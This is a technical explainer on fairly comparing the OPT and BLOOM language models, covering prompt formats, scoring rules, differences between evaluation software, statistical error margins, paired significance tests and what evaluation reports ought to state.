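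BLOOM's ability varies widely between the 46 languages it was trained on. In BigScience's tests with one example in the prompt, translations from English scored 45.0 into French, 27.2 into Hindi, 20.5 into Swahili and 2.6 into Yoruba, so including a language in the training data doesn't guarantee that the model can use it.

### What an English-only benchmark can say about BLOOM

An English benchmark such as HELM is useful to anyone who wants to use BLOOM for English. The two tokenisers differ least on English text, so a gap between the models on an ordinary English task is more likely to come from the training data or the network than from the tokeniser. Le Scao and colleagues accepted HELM's ranking and noted that BLOOM was about level with older English models such as the original GPT-3.

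HELM does not measure what BLOOM gained from its multilingual training. A good English score also does not show that BLOOM works well in another language. For example, its Yoruba translations are poor.

Adding other languages to a benchmark helps only if the report gives each language's score separately. An average over English, French and Hindi would put BLOOM far ahead of OPT, mainly because OPT can hardly process Hindi. French is a more informative test because both models can process it to some extent. The researcher should use texts originally written in French where possible, since the Flores sentences are translations from English and may be easier for a model that is strong in English.

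## Choosing the prompt format and the scoring rule

Even on a multiple-choice test, where every answer is right or wrong, a researcher comparing OPT and BLOOM has to decide what text to give each model and how to turn its probabilities into a choice. These decisions can change a score more than swapping one model for the other does. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, Liang and colleagues measured an accuracy of 79.1% for OPT-175B with one method and 30.2% with another, while guessing would give about 25%.

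### One question, three methods

Schaeffer and Koyejo use a school science question as an example. Slightly shortened, it asks which piece of safety equipment keeps mould spores out of the lungs. The options are safety goggles, breathing mask, rubber gloves and lead apron.

*Separate scoring* leaves the options out of the prompt, which is the question followed by "Answer:". The test software runs the model once for each option, on the prompt and that option together, and computes the log-likelihood of the option's text, including the space before it. It then picks the option with the highest log-likelihood.

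*Separate-calibrated scoring* corrects for answers that are likely after any question because they are common phrases. The software scores each answer a second time after a neutral prompt, such as "Answer:" with no question, and subtracts that log-likelihood from the first. The difference shows how much the question raised the answer's probability.

In *joint scoring*, the prompt lists the question's options as A to D, and the software compares only the probabilities of the four letters as the next token. One run of the model is enough, but the model has to connect each letter with its option, which separate scoring does not require.

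Separate scoring also needs a rule for length. An answer's total log-likelihood falls with each extra token, so raw totals favour short answers. EleutherAI's *Multiple Choice Normalization* describes two ways to adjust for length, dividing the total by the number of tokens or by the number of bytes. The log-likelihoods and token counts in this table are invented:

| | Safety goggles | Breathing mask | Rubber gloves | Lead apron | Choice |
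|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood after the question | −7.5 | −7.2 | −7.0 | −9.0 | Rubber gloves |
| Tokens | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | |
| Bytes, with the space | 15 | 15 | 14 | 11 | |
| Log-likelihood per token | −2.50 | −3.60 | −3.50 | −3.00 | Safety goggles |
| Log-likelihood per byte | −0.50 | −0.48 | −0.50 | −0.82 | Breathing mask |
| Log-likelihood after "Answer:" alone | −12.0 | −13.5 | −11.0 | −14.0 | |
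| Calibrated score | 4.5 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 5.0 | Breathing mask |
| Log-likelihood of the letter (joint) | −1.2 | −1.4 | −1.6 | −1.9 | Safety goggles |

The same predictions after the question lead to rubber gloves, safety goggles or the correct breathing mask, depending on the rule.

Dividing by tokens is a poor choice for comparing OPT with BLOOM because their tokenisers can split the same answer into different numbers of tokens. Suppose a second model gave all four answers the same log-likelihoods as in the table, but its tokeniser kept "goggles" whole. "Safety goggles" would have two tokens and score −3.75, so the second model would choose the lead apron instead. For this reason, EleutherAI's lm-eval leaves out per-token scores and reports accuracy using both raw totals and totals adjusted for length. OpenAI used per-token scores for most of GPT-3's tests.

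EleutherAI describes lm-eval's length adjustment as per byte, while Schaeffer and Koyejo describe it as per character. The two are the same for plain English, but they can give different answers when the options mix scripts, such as a name in Latin letters beside one in Hindi. Each Hindi letter takes three bytes, so dividing by bytes favours the Hindi answer.

Averaging is also biased, because it can favor long answers whose later words are predictable. In "United Arab Emirates", for example, the last word is almost certain once the model has seen the first two, which improves the average. Answers of very different lengths therefore cause problems under any of these rules, and a test whose options are about equally long is a safer basis for comparing models.

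On StereoSet, which tests preference for stereotypes, Zhang and colleagues divided scores by the number of tokens, where earlier work had divided by the number of characters. This did not favour OPT over GPT-3, because both use GPT-2's tokeniser. But their figures are not comparable with StereoSet scores normalised by characters, and if BLOOM were added under the same rule, its different tokeniser would affect the comparison. To put all three models in one table, researchers would need to score OPT and BLOOM again per character and take GPT-3's score only from a paper that did the same.

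### HELM's format experiments

Liang and colleagues scored six models with all three methods. One was Anthropic-LM, a 52-billion-parameter model that the AI company Anthropic had trained further on human feedback. The other five were open-weight models, including OPT-175B and BLOOM. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

| | Separate | Separate-calibrated | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, OPT-175B | 79.1 | 54.8 | 30.2 |
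| OpenBookQA, OPT-175B | 44.6 | 58.6 | 30.9 |
| OpenBookQA, Anthropic-LM | 44.4 | 55.8 | 69.6 |

On HellaSwag, all six models did best with separate scoring and worst with joint scoring. Liang and colleagues found this unsurprising because each option continues an unfinished text, and base models are trained to continue text. Calibration may lower scores on this test because only the correct endings were written by people, so how natural an ending looks on its own is a clue to the right answer, and calibration subtracts that clue.

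On OpenBookQA, an elementary science test, how OPT-175B and Anthropic-LM compared depended on the scoring method. They were within 3 points of each other under separate scoring, with or without calibration, but Anthropic-LM led by almost 40 points under joint scoring. With each model's best method, Anthropic-LM led by 11 points. The pattern was similar on MMLU and on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. On all three tests, separate scoring with calibration was generally the most accurate method for the five open models and joint scoring the least accurate, while joint scoring was the most accurate for Anthropic-LM.

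These experiments changed more than the layout of the question. On HellaSwag, the separate prompts contained no solved examples and the joint prompt contained five. Examples usually raise scores, so they probably did not cause the low joint scores, which might have been even lower without them.

The results also affect how to read HELM's main ranking. Liang and colleagues used joint scoring by default for MMLU and TruthfulQA, saying that it takes one query per question, leaves room for solved examples, and copes better with options such as "none of the above". They found that the best open model was usually within 5 points of the best of the others, but MMLU and TruthfulQA were among the few exceptions. They described the exceptions as tests that depend more on knowledge. The format probably contributed too, since it was the one that suited the open models least on these two tests. A researcher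 who wants to know how much OPT or BLOOM learned about the subjects in MMLU should not rely on the joint score alone.

Even which model ran faster depended on the scoring method. Liang and colleagues reported that BLOOM took 0.075 seconds with separate scoring and 0.271 with joint scoring, while OPT took 0.71 and 0.187. They noted that the models were nearly the same size and ran on the same infrastructure, but did not explain the reversal. OPT's 0.71 may be missing a zero, since it is the only figure with two decimal places and 0.071 would be close to BLOOM's time. If the times are per query, BLOOM's saving from separate scoring also largely disappears, because four separate queries take 0.30 seconds.

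The wording of the prompt also mattered. Liang and colleagues varied the instructions and the labels before and after the input on four tasks. One was open-book NaturalQuestions, where the model reads a passage and answers a question that someone had typed into Google. On this task, one variant gave Anthropic-LM an accuracy of 67.3% but cut BLOOM's from about 60% to 8.5%. BLOOM could evidently do the task, so the 8.5% reflects the prompt. Liang and colleagues suspected that some variants interacted badly with particular tokenisers, as a stray space at the end of a prompt can. For GLM-130B, the best variant on all four tasks opened by describing the model as an expert AI assistant, but this was not the best opening for every model.

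The number of solved examples in the prompt can also shift a comparison. Adding one example helped every model on nearly every task, and some went from 0% accuracy to a usable score. On a news summarisation test, though, almost all the models did better with no examples. Beyond one example, most models improved inconsistently, but OPT-175B kept improving up to 16 examples on NaturalQuestions, film reviews and toxic comments. A study that uses 16 examples will therefore tend to favour OPT-175B more than a study that uses two.

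### Three programs, three MMLU scores

Two researchers can also choose the same model, the same questions and the same number of examples and still get different scores, because their test programs differ. This caused a public dispute in 2023. Hugging Face ran the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of open-weight models, and users noticed that LLaMA's MMLU score there was much lower than the one in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traces the difference to the software. The leaderboard used lm-eval, while Meta had adapted the program written by MMLU's creators at the University of California, Berkeley. Hugging Face's staff ran both, along with HELM's version, with five solved examples in every prompt:

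| Program | Prompt | The model is right if |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Names the subject, then gives the question and options | The correct letter is the most probable of the four letters |
| HELM | The same, with "Question:" before the question | The correct letter is the most probable of all possible next tokens |
| lm-eval, January 2023 | No subject line; adds "Question:" and "Choices:" | The correct letter together with its answer text is the most probable of the four such strings |

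The original program is more lenient than HELM's. Hugging Face gives the example of a model whose most probable next token is "Zygote", but which assigns the correct letter a higher probability than the other three. The original program marks this answer right, while HELM's marks it wrong. The old lm-eval version listed the options in the prompt, as joint scoring does, but scored the full text of each one, which brought back the problem of answer length.

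| MMLU accuracy, % | Original | HELM | lm-eval, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| RedPajama-7B | 26.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

Falcon-40B came first with lm-eval but third with the other two programs, behind LLaMA-65B and LLaMA-30B. The old lm-eval method lowered the scores of strong models and raised those of weak ones. GPT-NeoX, the model in the table closest to OPT and BLOOM in age and kind, scored barely above chance with the original program and 8 points above chance with lm-eval.

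HELM's stricter rule should never give a higher score than the original one on the same prompt, because a letter that is more probable than every other token is also more probable than the other three letters. Yet Falcon-7B scored 2.4 points higher with HELM's program, so something besides the scoring rule must differ. It could be the order of the examples, which Hugging Face did not investigate, or the small changes in wording.

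According to Biderman and colleagues, the official MMLU script averages over all the questions, and averaging the scores of the 57 subjects instead changes the result by several points.

LLaMA's low lm-eval scores may also have had a second cause. A participant in a Hugging Face discussion thread about the leaderboard reported a fault in how lm-eval encoded the prompt and the answer, which put LLaMA models at a disadvantage. MMLU scores for LLaMA-based models looked normal after the developers merged two fixes. The fault would help explain why LLaMA-30B lost 13 points under lm-eval while Falcon-40B, which was nearly as accurate, lost 3. Biderman and colleagues warn that test software usually tokenises the prompt and the answer separately and then joins the tokens, and that the result can differ from tokenising the whole text at once.

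EleutherAI's volunteers changed lm-eval to match the original program, and Hugging Face began rerunning every model. MMLU scores remained hard to compare across models. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) announced a separate leaderboard because of continuing problems with how developers ran the test. The leaderboard uses the same simple prompts for every model, and all the raw prompts and predictions are public.

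### What the developers of lm-eval recommend

Biderman and colleagues, who develop lm-eval, ask researchers to publish the exact code behind a score. Researchers who cannot do so should at least publish the full prompts, how they normalised for length, how they extracted answers from generated text, and how much they adjusted the prompts, for which models and on which data. Those who use lm-eval can cover much of this by naming the task and the software version, which matters, as the LLaMA scores show. Biderman and colleagues also advise reading a sample of the outputs before believing a very high or very low score, which would soon have exposed a case like BLOOM's 8.5%.

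The developers of lm-eval choose a default format for each test. They first look for a procedure that people who train models agree on, then for a clear official implementation, then for a procedure that evaluators agree on. If none of these exists, they pick the common version they prefer. They put people who train models first partly because many of them do not release the model they tested, so other researchers can only compare with its published scores by copying the set-up.

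This rule could lead a researcher who follows the newest convention to test OPT and BLOOM in the format that suits them least. The same paper describes published evaluations as advertisements, and developers have a reason to favour formats that raise their own models' scores. The convention also changes as new models appear. For ARC, a set of school science questions, OpenAI used calibrated scoring with GPT-3, but Biderman and colleagues believe that the developers of Mistral and the later Llama models used joint scoring without documenting it.

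### One format for all models, or each model's best

Liang and colleagues argue for giving every model the same simple prompts. People do not tune their prompts to each model, so they are better served by models that respond well to ordinary requests. A fixed format also prevents anyone from raising one model's score by working harder on its prompts. On this view, BLOOM's 8.5% is a real result because it shows that a reasonable prompt can make BLOOM nearly useless on a task it can otherwise do.

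The case against is that no format is neutral. Biderman and colleagues tested five base models on ARC's harder questions, with no solved examples:

| Accuracy, % | Separate | Joint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0 | 26.6 |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2 | 25.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.5 | 42.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1 | 72.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7 | 81.3 |

Mixtral leads GPT-NeoX by 19 points under separate scoring and by 55 under joint scoring. On ARC's easier questions, GPT-NeoX scored 72.4% with separate scoring and 26.5% with joint scoring. Biderman and colleagues read its outputs and concluded that it was not following the format. They point out that if joint scoring had been the standard when the model came out, researchers might have decided that its training corpus, the Pile, was worthless, and spent months looking for faults in it. Much of OPT's corpus also comes from the Pile, so researchers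 could have made the same mistake with OPT.

Both Mistral models did much better with joint scoring even though they were not instruction-tuned, so Anthropic-LM's better results with that format may not come from its training on human feedback. More capable base models also seem able to handle lettered options.

Testing each model in its best format estimates what the model can do when the prompt suits it, while testing in a fixed format estimates what someone gets who uses that prompt. The first is useful for asking whether BLOOM's training data taught it elementary science, and the second is useful for someone who has to use one prompt with several models. BigScience averages over several randomly drawn prompts, which is a compromise between the two.

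A researcher who tries many prompts on the test questions and reports the highest score is tuning on the test set, and part of that score is luck. Suppose a model would get 50% with any of ten prompts on an endless supply of questions. On a test of 200 questions, each score will typically be off by about 3.5 points, and the best of ten independent scores would average about 55%. The real inflation would be smaller, because all ten prompts are tested on the same questions and their errors are correlated. But it would be enough to reverse a close comparison, especially if the researcher tried ten prompts on BLOOM and two on OPT.

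According to EleutherAI, OpenAI used calibrated scoring for GPT-3 on ARC, OpenBookQA and RACE, a reading test, and gave no reason for choosing those three except that calibration improved results. HELM's figures suggest that the choice was sensible for OpenBookQA, where it raised OPT's accuracy by 14 points. Readers still need to know which questions OpenAI used to make that choice.

The remedy is to choose the format using questions outside the test. The researcher could list a few formats, such as the three scoring methods with three wordings each, and try all nine on those questions with both OPT and BLOOM. The researcher then tests each model in its own best format and in one format shared by both. If OPT leads in both comparisons, the ranking does not depend on this choice. If the order changes, the report should give both results and point out the change.

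A fixed format carries a similar risk, because developers can tune their models to it. Biderman and colleagues report that people fine-tuned models to fit the Open LLM Leaderboard's format, down to the characters that separated parts of the prompt. The original OPT and BLOOM weights are older than the leaderboard, so this cannot have affected them, but it could affect a newer model in the same table.

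Liang and colleagues acknowledged that treating every model the same way can be unfair. They gave five examples to every model, including T0++, a BigScience model designed to work without them. They recommended that developers state how their models should be evaluated, which would settle many arguments but also give developers more control over their scores.

### How much of this remains in 2026

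Current models are much less sensitive to the wording of a simple multiple-choice question. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research group Epoch AI, compares four programs that run GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. The programs use different prompts and different default settings for randomness. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and settings on gpt-oss, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and repeated runs of a single program varied about as much. The choice of prompt on such a test hardly matters for a model like this, but it still matters for OPT and BLOOM because their weights have not changed.

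Among newer models, the larger differences in scores come from the software around the model. When a model works as an agent, for example fixing bugs in a program, it runs inside a *scaffold* that supplies its instructions and tools. Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold moved scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of bug fixing, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model. Evaluators therefore face the same choice between uniform and tailored scaffolds as they did with prompts. Epoch AI recommends a standard scaffold for comparing models and the best available product for finding out what a model can do. It also warns that tailoring the scaffold to each model risks tuning on the test.

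Scores for the same open-weight model can also differ when researchers use it through hosting companies. Epoch AI found that some hosts returned errors or cut answers short, and its experiment counted failed requests as wrong answers. A team that runs OPT or BLOOM on its own machines avoids these hosting problems.

Comparing one of these older models with a current commercial one is harder to set up. Biderman and colleagues note that many paid interfaces do not return the probabilities that separate scoring needs. In those cases, the researcher can only ask the commercial model to write out an answer. Asking OPT to do the same puts it close to the joint format, where it scored 30.9% on OpenBookQA. If the researcher scores OPT separately instead, the two models have taken different tests. The researcher should report OPT's score both ways, so that readers can see how much of the gap depends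 on the format.

New models are also still inconsistent on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find simple, arranged in families of four closely related prompts. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the prompts of a family. Across the 18 models, the gap between the most forgiving and the strictest way of scoring a family ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

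For the best models, independent errors would account for most of that fall, since a model that is right 97% of the time would be right four times in a row only 88.5% of the time. The fall therefore does not show that particular wordings confuse these models. The related prompts are also different questions, not one question in different formats, so the exam measures something other than what HELM varied. Kelly and colleagues made only about a fifth of the prompts public, which makes it harder to tune a model or a prompt to the rest.

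The same strict standard can be applied to formats by counting a question as right only if the model answers it correctly under separate, calibrated and joint scoring. A model's score on this measure cannot exceed its score in its worst format, so on OpenBookQA, OPT-175B could score at most 30.9% and Anthropic-LM at most 44.4%.

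## Deciding whether a difference is real, and reporting it

OPT and BLOOM will rarely get exactly the same score, even with the same questions, prompts and scoring rule. Some gaps would vanish or reverse on another set of questions of the same kind, or with other solved examples in the prompt. A researcher can estimate how large such accidental gaps tend to be, then check whether the observed gap is larger.

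### The margin of error on one score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. The score is an estimate of the model's accuracy over the whole pool. The *standard error* is the typical distance between the two, and when every answer is either right or wrong it is:

standard error = √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / number of questions)

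An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score contains the pool accuracy for about 95% of draws. A model that scores 70% on CB's 56 questions has a standard error of 6.1 points and a margin of 12 points, so its pool accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 82%.

| Test | Questions | 95% margin at 70% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CB | 56 | ±12.0 points |
| WSC | 104 | ±8.8 |
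| RTE | 277 | ±5.4 |
| WiC | 638 | ±3.6 |
| One HELM scenario | Up to 1,000 | ±2.8 |
| BoolQ | About 3,200 | ±1.6 |

Zhang and colleagues give the sizes of CB and WSC in the OPT paper, and *Dynamic Self-Distillation via Previous Mini-batches for Fine-tuning Small Language Models* (2024) gives the size of WiC. The OPT paper also lists the size of BoolQ as 277, but that figure almost certainly belongs to RTE. *IAPT* (2024) describes splitting the public validation sets in half, leaving about 1,600 questions in each half of BoolQ and about 100 in each half of RTE.

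The slip affects an explanation in the OPT paper. Zhang and colleagues attributed BoolQ's erratic scores to a small validation set, but 3,200 questions are plenty. Unless Meta tested on only part of BoolQ, their other explanation is better. Both model families scored close to what a model would get by always giving the same answer, so a slight shift in probability between "yes" and "no" could flip many answers at once.

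The formula is less reliable on small tests. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of tests with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, the usual "95%" intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The formula fails at the extremes, where a model that answers all 56 CB questions correctly gets a margin of zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which contains every accuracy that would make the observed score unsurprising. For a perfect score on CB, it runs from 94% to 100%. The two formulas give nearly the same interval for scores near the middle. For BLOOM's 27 correct answers on CB in Bloomberg's tests, the usual formula gives 35% to 61% and Wilson's gives 36% to 61%.

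Neither formula applies to the F1 scores in Meta's hate speech tests, because F1 is not an average over questions. Bowyer and colleagues compute an interval for F1 by simulation from four counts, which are the numbers of hateful and harmless statements that the model labelled correctly and incorrectly. A paper that reports F1 should also publish these counts.

The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. Miller gives a *clustered* standard error, which allows for this. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, clustering raised the standard error of an Anthropic model's score from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On RACE-H, with about three questions per passage, it raised the standard error only from 0.46 to 0.51. Translated tests have the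 same problem. The TokSuite team put 40 questions into five languages, which gives 40 independent questions, not 200.

### Comparing two models question by question

Suppose two invented models, E and F, answer the same 1,000 questions and score 70% and 66%. If the researcher has only the two scores, the standard error of the gap is √(SE_E² + SE_F²), or 2.1 points. The margin is 4.1 points, so the 4-point gap could be an accident. With each model's individual answers, the researcher can count how often they disagree:

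| | F right | F wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| E right | 600 | 100 | 700 |
| E wrong | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Total | 660 | 340 | 1,000 |

Only the 160 questions on which one model was right and the other wrong can separate them. Calling the two counts b and c, and the number of questions n:

standard error of the gap = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

This gives 1.3 points, so the margin on E's 4-point lead is 2.5 points, which puts the true lead between 1.5 and 6.5 points. Pairing helps because models tend to get the same questions wrong. If E's successes were independent of F's, the two would disagree on about 436 questions, and the margin would again be 4.1 points.

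On small tests, the exact McNemar test is safer. It treats each disagreement as a coin toss and gives the probability that fair coins would produce a split at least as uneven. For E and F, whose disagreements split 100 to 60, that probability is about 0.002. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) uses this test to compare models on 1,664 questions about patient records.

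BLOOM's 27-to-25 lead over OPT-66B on CB is also far from significant under the McNemar test. The test favours BLOOM most if BLOOM got two questions right that OPT missed and OPT got none right that BLOOM missed. Even then the p-value is 0.5, the same as the chance that two fair coins land the same way up. Five disagreements that all favour one model give a p-value of 6%, so a lead of fewer than six questions can never pass the usual 5% threshold. On CB, six questions are 11 percentage points.

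The HELM team published every model's answers, so anyone can make a paired comparison of OPT-175B and BLOOM on HELM's scenarios without running either model. A paired comparison is impossible when one score comes from another team's paper without the individual answers. Meta's comparison of OPT with OpenAI's published GPT-3 scores therefore has a wider margin of error than if Meta had rerun GPT-3, and the two set-ups also differed.

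If only the scores are available, a rough rule is that the standard error of a paired gap is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found this on most tests after comparing more than 100,000 pairs of models. A gap between two models at about 70% on a HELM scenario should therefore exceed roughly 3 points to be taken seriously. Wang suspects that the rule holds because current models are trained on similar data with similar methods. OPT and BLOOM were trained on quite different corpora, so they may disagree more often, and the gap may need to be larger.

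Before running a test, a researcher can also work out how small a gap it could detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a real gap at the 5% threshold, Miller's formula simplifies, when each model answers each question once, to:

smallest detectable gap ≈ 2.8 × √(share of questions on which the models disagree / number of questions)

If two models disagree on 16% of questions, as E and F do, the smallest detectable gap is about 3.5 points on a HELM scenario, 11 on WSC and 15 on CB. A difference between BLOOM and OPT would therefore have to be very large to be detectable on CB.

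### Other sources of variation

These margins account only for the choice of test questions. Different solved examples, another wording or a second training run could also change the score.

Scores also vary between runs when models write out their answers, because the models choose each token partly by chance. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that, over 20 runs of each of nine models, accuracy varied by up to 15 points on a 30-question maths competition. Averaging the scores of several answers per question reduces this variation. It does not arise when the software compares log-likelihoods, as most tests of OPT and BLOOM do.

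With the weights, a researcher can score each question by the probability that the model gives the correct option, rather than marking it right or wrong. In an example from Miller, this score has one-third the variance of grading one randomly sampled answer per question.

The choice of solved examples in the prompt can change a model's score a great deal. Liang and colleagues tested models in HELM with three sets of examples and took the difference between each model's best and worst accuracy on each scenario. For 24 of 28 models, including OPT and BLOOM, the median difference across scenarios was below 0.03. But on open-book NaturalQuestions, the typical model's scores differed by 0.173. GPT-3 davinci's F1 there was 0.376, 0.611 and 0.636 with the three sets, so a team that tried only the first set would have badly underrated it.

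Three sets are enough to reveal such a problem but not to measure it. Davinci's average is 0.54, and the standard interval for an average of three runs that far apart is ±0.36. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) finds that, for the same computing time, running 3,000 questions with a randomly chosen set for each ranks models more reliably than running 1,000 questions with all three sets. HELM's fixed sets are closer to the situation of a user who has only a few examples and must use them for everything.

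Choosing the best of several prompts can also make luck look like ability. In BigScience's SuperGLUE tests, most averages over the five prompts were close to chance. Guessing on WSC's 104 questions gives a standard error of 4.9 points, so the best of five independent guessing runs would average about 56% rather than 50%. *OLMES* (2024) found later models generally robust to small changes in wording and examples, but researchers cannot assume this for models from 2022, because BLOOM's performance collapsed under one HELM prompt.

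OPT-175B and BLOOM were each trained once, so nobody can measure how much either would change if its developers trained it again. For OPT, a faithful repeat can't even be defined, because the team changed the learning rate during the run and those changes visibly affected how well the model predicted held-out text. The training run can matter, as Wang found by comparing smaller models that differed only in their random training seed. On Natural Questions, more pairs differed significantly than the choice of questions could explain, while on HellaSwag fewer did. A significant gap between OPT and BLOOM therefore applies only to these two sets of weights, and training either model again might have given a different gap.

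### Averages and win rates

An average over tasks depends on which tasks are included. On BIG-bench Hard, BLOOM-176B's lead over OPT-66B would shrink from 5.3 points to 3.5 without the two tasks that contributed most to it. In such cases it helps to also count how many tasks each model wins. BLOOM won 15 and lost five. If the two models were equally likely to win each task, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time, so BLOOM's lead is probably not due to those two tasks alone.

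HELM ranks models by their win rate in head-to-head comparisons, so a model's position depends on its rivals too. Take four invented models and two tasks:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model G | 60 | 50 |
| Model H | 50 | 60 |
| Rival P | 55 | 70 |
| Rival Q | 70 | 55 |

If the benchmark includes G, H and P, G wins two of its four comparisons and H wins one. If Q replaces P, H wins two and G wins one. The order of G and H reverses although neither model's scores have changed. In HELM, eight of the 28 general text models came from OpenAI and four from Cohere, so a high win rate partly reflects beating those two companies' models. Five models also had no HellaSwag scores because they did not provide the probabilities it requires.

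A win rate also counts a 0.1-point lead the same as a 30-point lead. On HELM's film review test, nine models, including OPT and BLOOM, were about 95% accurate, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points on each score. Chance largely decided the 36 comparisons among them, but all 36 counted toward the ranking.

Making many comparisons produces false alarms. If OPT and BLOOM were equally good at 16 independent scenarios, testing each at the 5% threshold would still find at least one "significant" gap 56% of the time. If 30 equally good models were compared on one scenario, about 22 of the 435 possible pairs would show a "significant" gap by chance. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which lowers it to about 0.3% for 16 scenarios.

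Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, offers a single statistical model for comparing any number of language models on the same questions. After applying it to six models and 1,497 questions, Mandujano Reyes concluded that ranking claims hold up only when the analysis accounts for both pairing and multiple comparisons. Wang points out that printing one error bar per model on a leaderboard doesn't solve the problem, because the margin of error for a difference depends on which two models are compared. OPT-66B and OPT-175B probably fail on many of the same questions, so the margin of error for the difference between them is likely to be narrower than for the difference between either one and BLOOM.

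Software now does much of this work. *evalci* (2026) describes a free Python library that takes question-by-question results from test programs such as lm-eval and HELM and returns intervals, significance tests and corrected tables for many models. Such tools are needed because typical evaluations understate their uncertainty. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's 2026 finding that their standard errors are 40% to 60% too small.

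### Showing that two models are level

Several published conclusions about OPT and BLOOM are claims of parity, such as that OPT is comparable to GPT-3 or that BLOOM is level with OPT on SuperGLUE. Finding no significant gap does not establish parity, because a very small test will almost never detect a gap even if one exists. On CB, the true gap could be 10 points even when the measured difference is not significant.

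Showing that two models are level usually takes more questions than showing that they differ. The researcher decides in advance how large a gap would still count as level, then checks that the whole confidence interval for the gap fits within that limit. Suppose the limit is 3 points and the models disagree on 16% of 1,000 questions. The margin of error is then 2.5 points, so the observed gap must be under half a point. With 4,000 questions, the observed gap could be up to 1.8 points.

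*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses such limits and a null test, in which the researchers compare two samples from the same model. To apply this test to OPT-175B and BLOOM, researchers could run OPT-175B twice with different solved examples and put both runs through the whole analysis as if they came from two models. If the two runs differ by 3 points, a 3-point lead over BLOOM is little evidence of a real difference between the models.

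### What to report

Repeating everything is expensive. HELM's full set of tests took 3,400 processor hours for OPT-175B and 4,200 for BLOOM. Pairing the answers and publishing the details cost almost nothing. Miller suggests giving the gap, its standard error, its interval and the correlation between the two models' scores. For E and F that would be +4.0 points (1.3), +1.5 to +6.5, correlation 0.64. The other details a reader needs are these:

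| Item | What to state for OPT and BLOOM |
|---|---|
| Model version | Exact size; base model or instruction-tuned (BLOOMZ, OPT-IML); final weights or a checkpoint; number format used to run it. For a commercial model, the dates of the test |
| Tokeniser | Which one, tokens per byte on the test text, and how many prompts the software shortened |
| Prompt | The full text, including spaces, solved examples and their order; how many wordings and example sets, and how the researcher chose them |
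| Scoring rule | Separate, calibrated or joint; for generated text, where the output stops and which word-splitting rule the metric uses |
| Length normalisation | None or per byte, not per token |
| Test program | Name, version, task name and any changes |
| Baselines | For each score, whether the team ran the model or copied the figure, and from where |
| Contamination | Which checks the team ran, on which corpus, and the scores without any suspect questions |
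| Uncertainty | Numbers of questions and clusters, the paired gap with its interval, the number of comparisons and the correction for them |
| Claim | The models, tasks, languages and prompts it covers. "BLOOM scored lower than OPT-175B on these English tests" needs only a paired comparison; "multilingual training lowers English accuracy" needs models that differ in nothing else |
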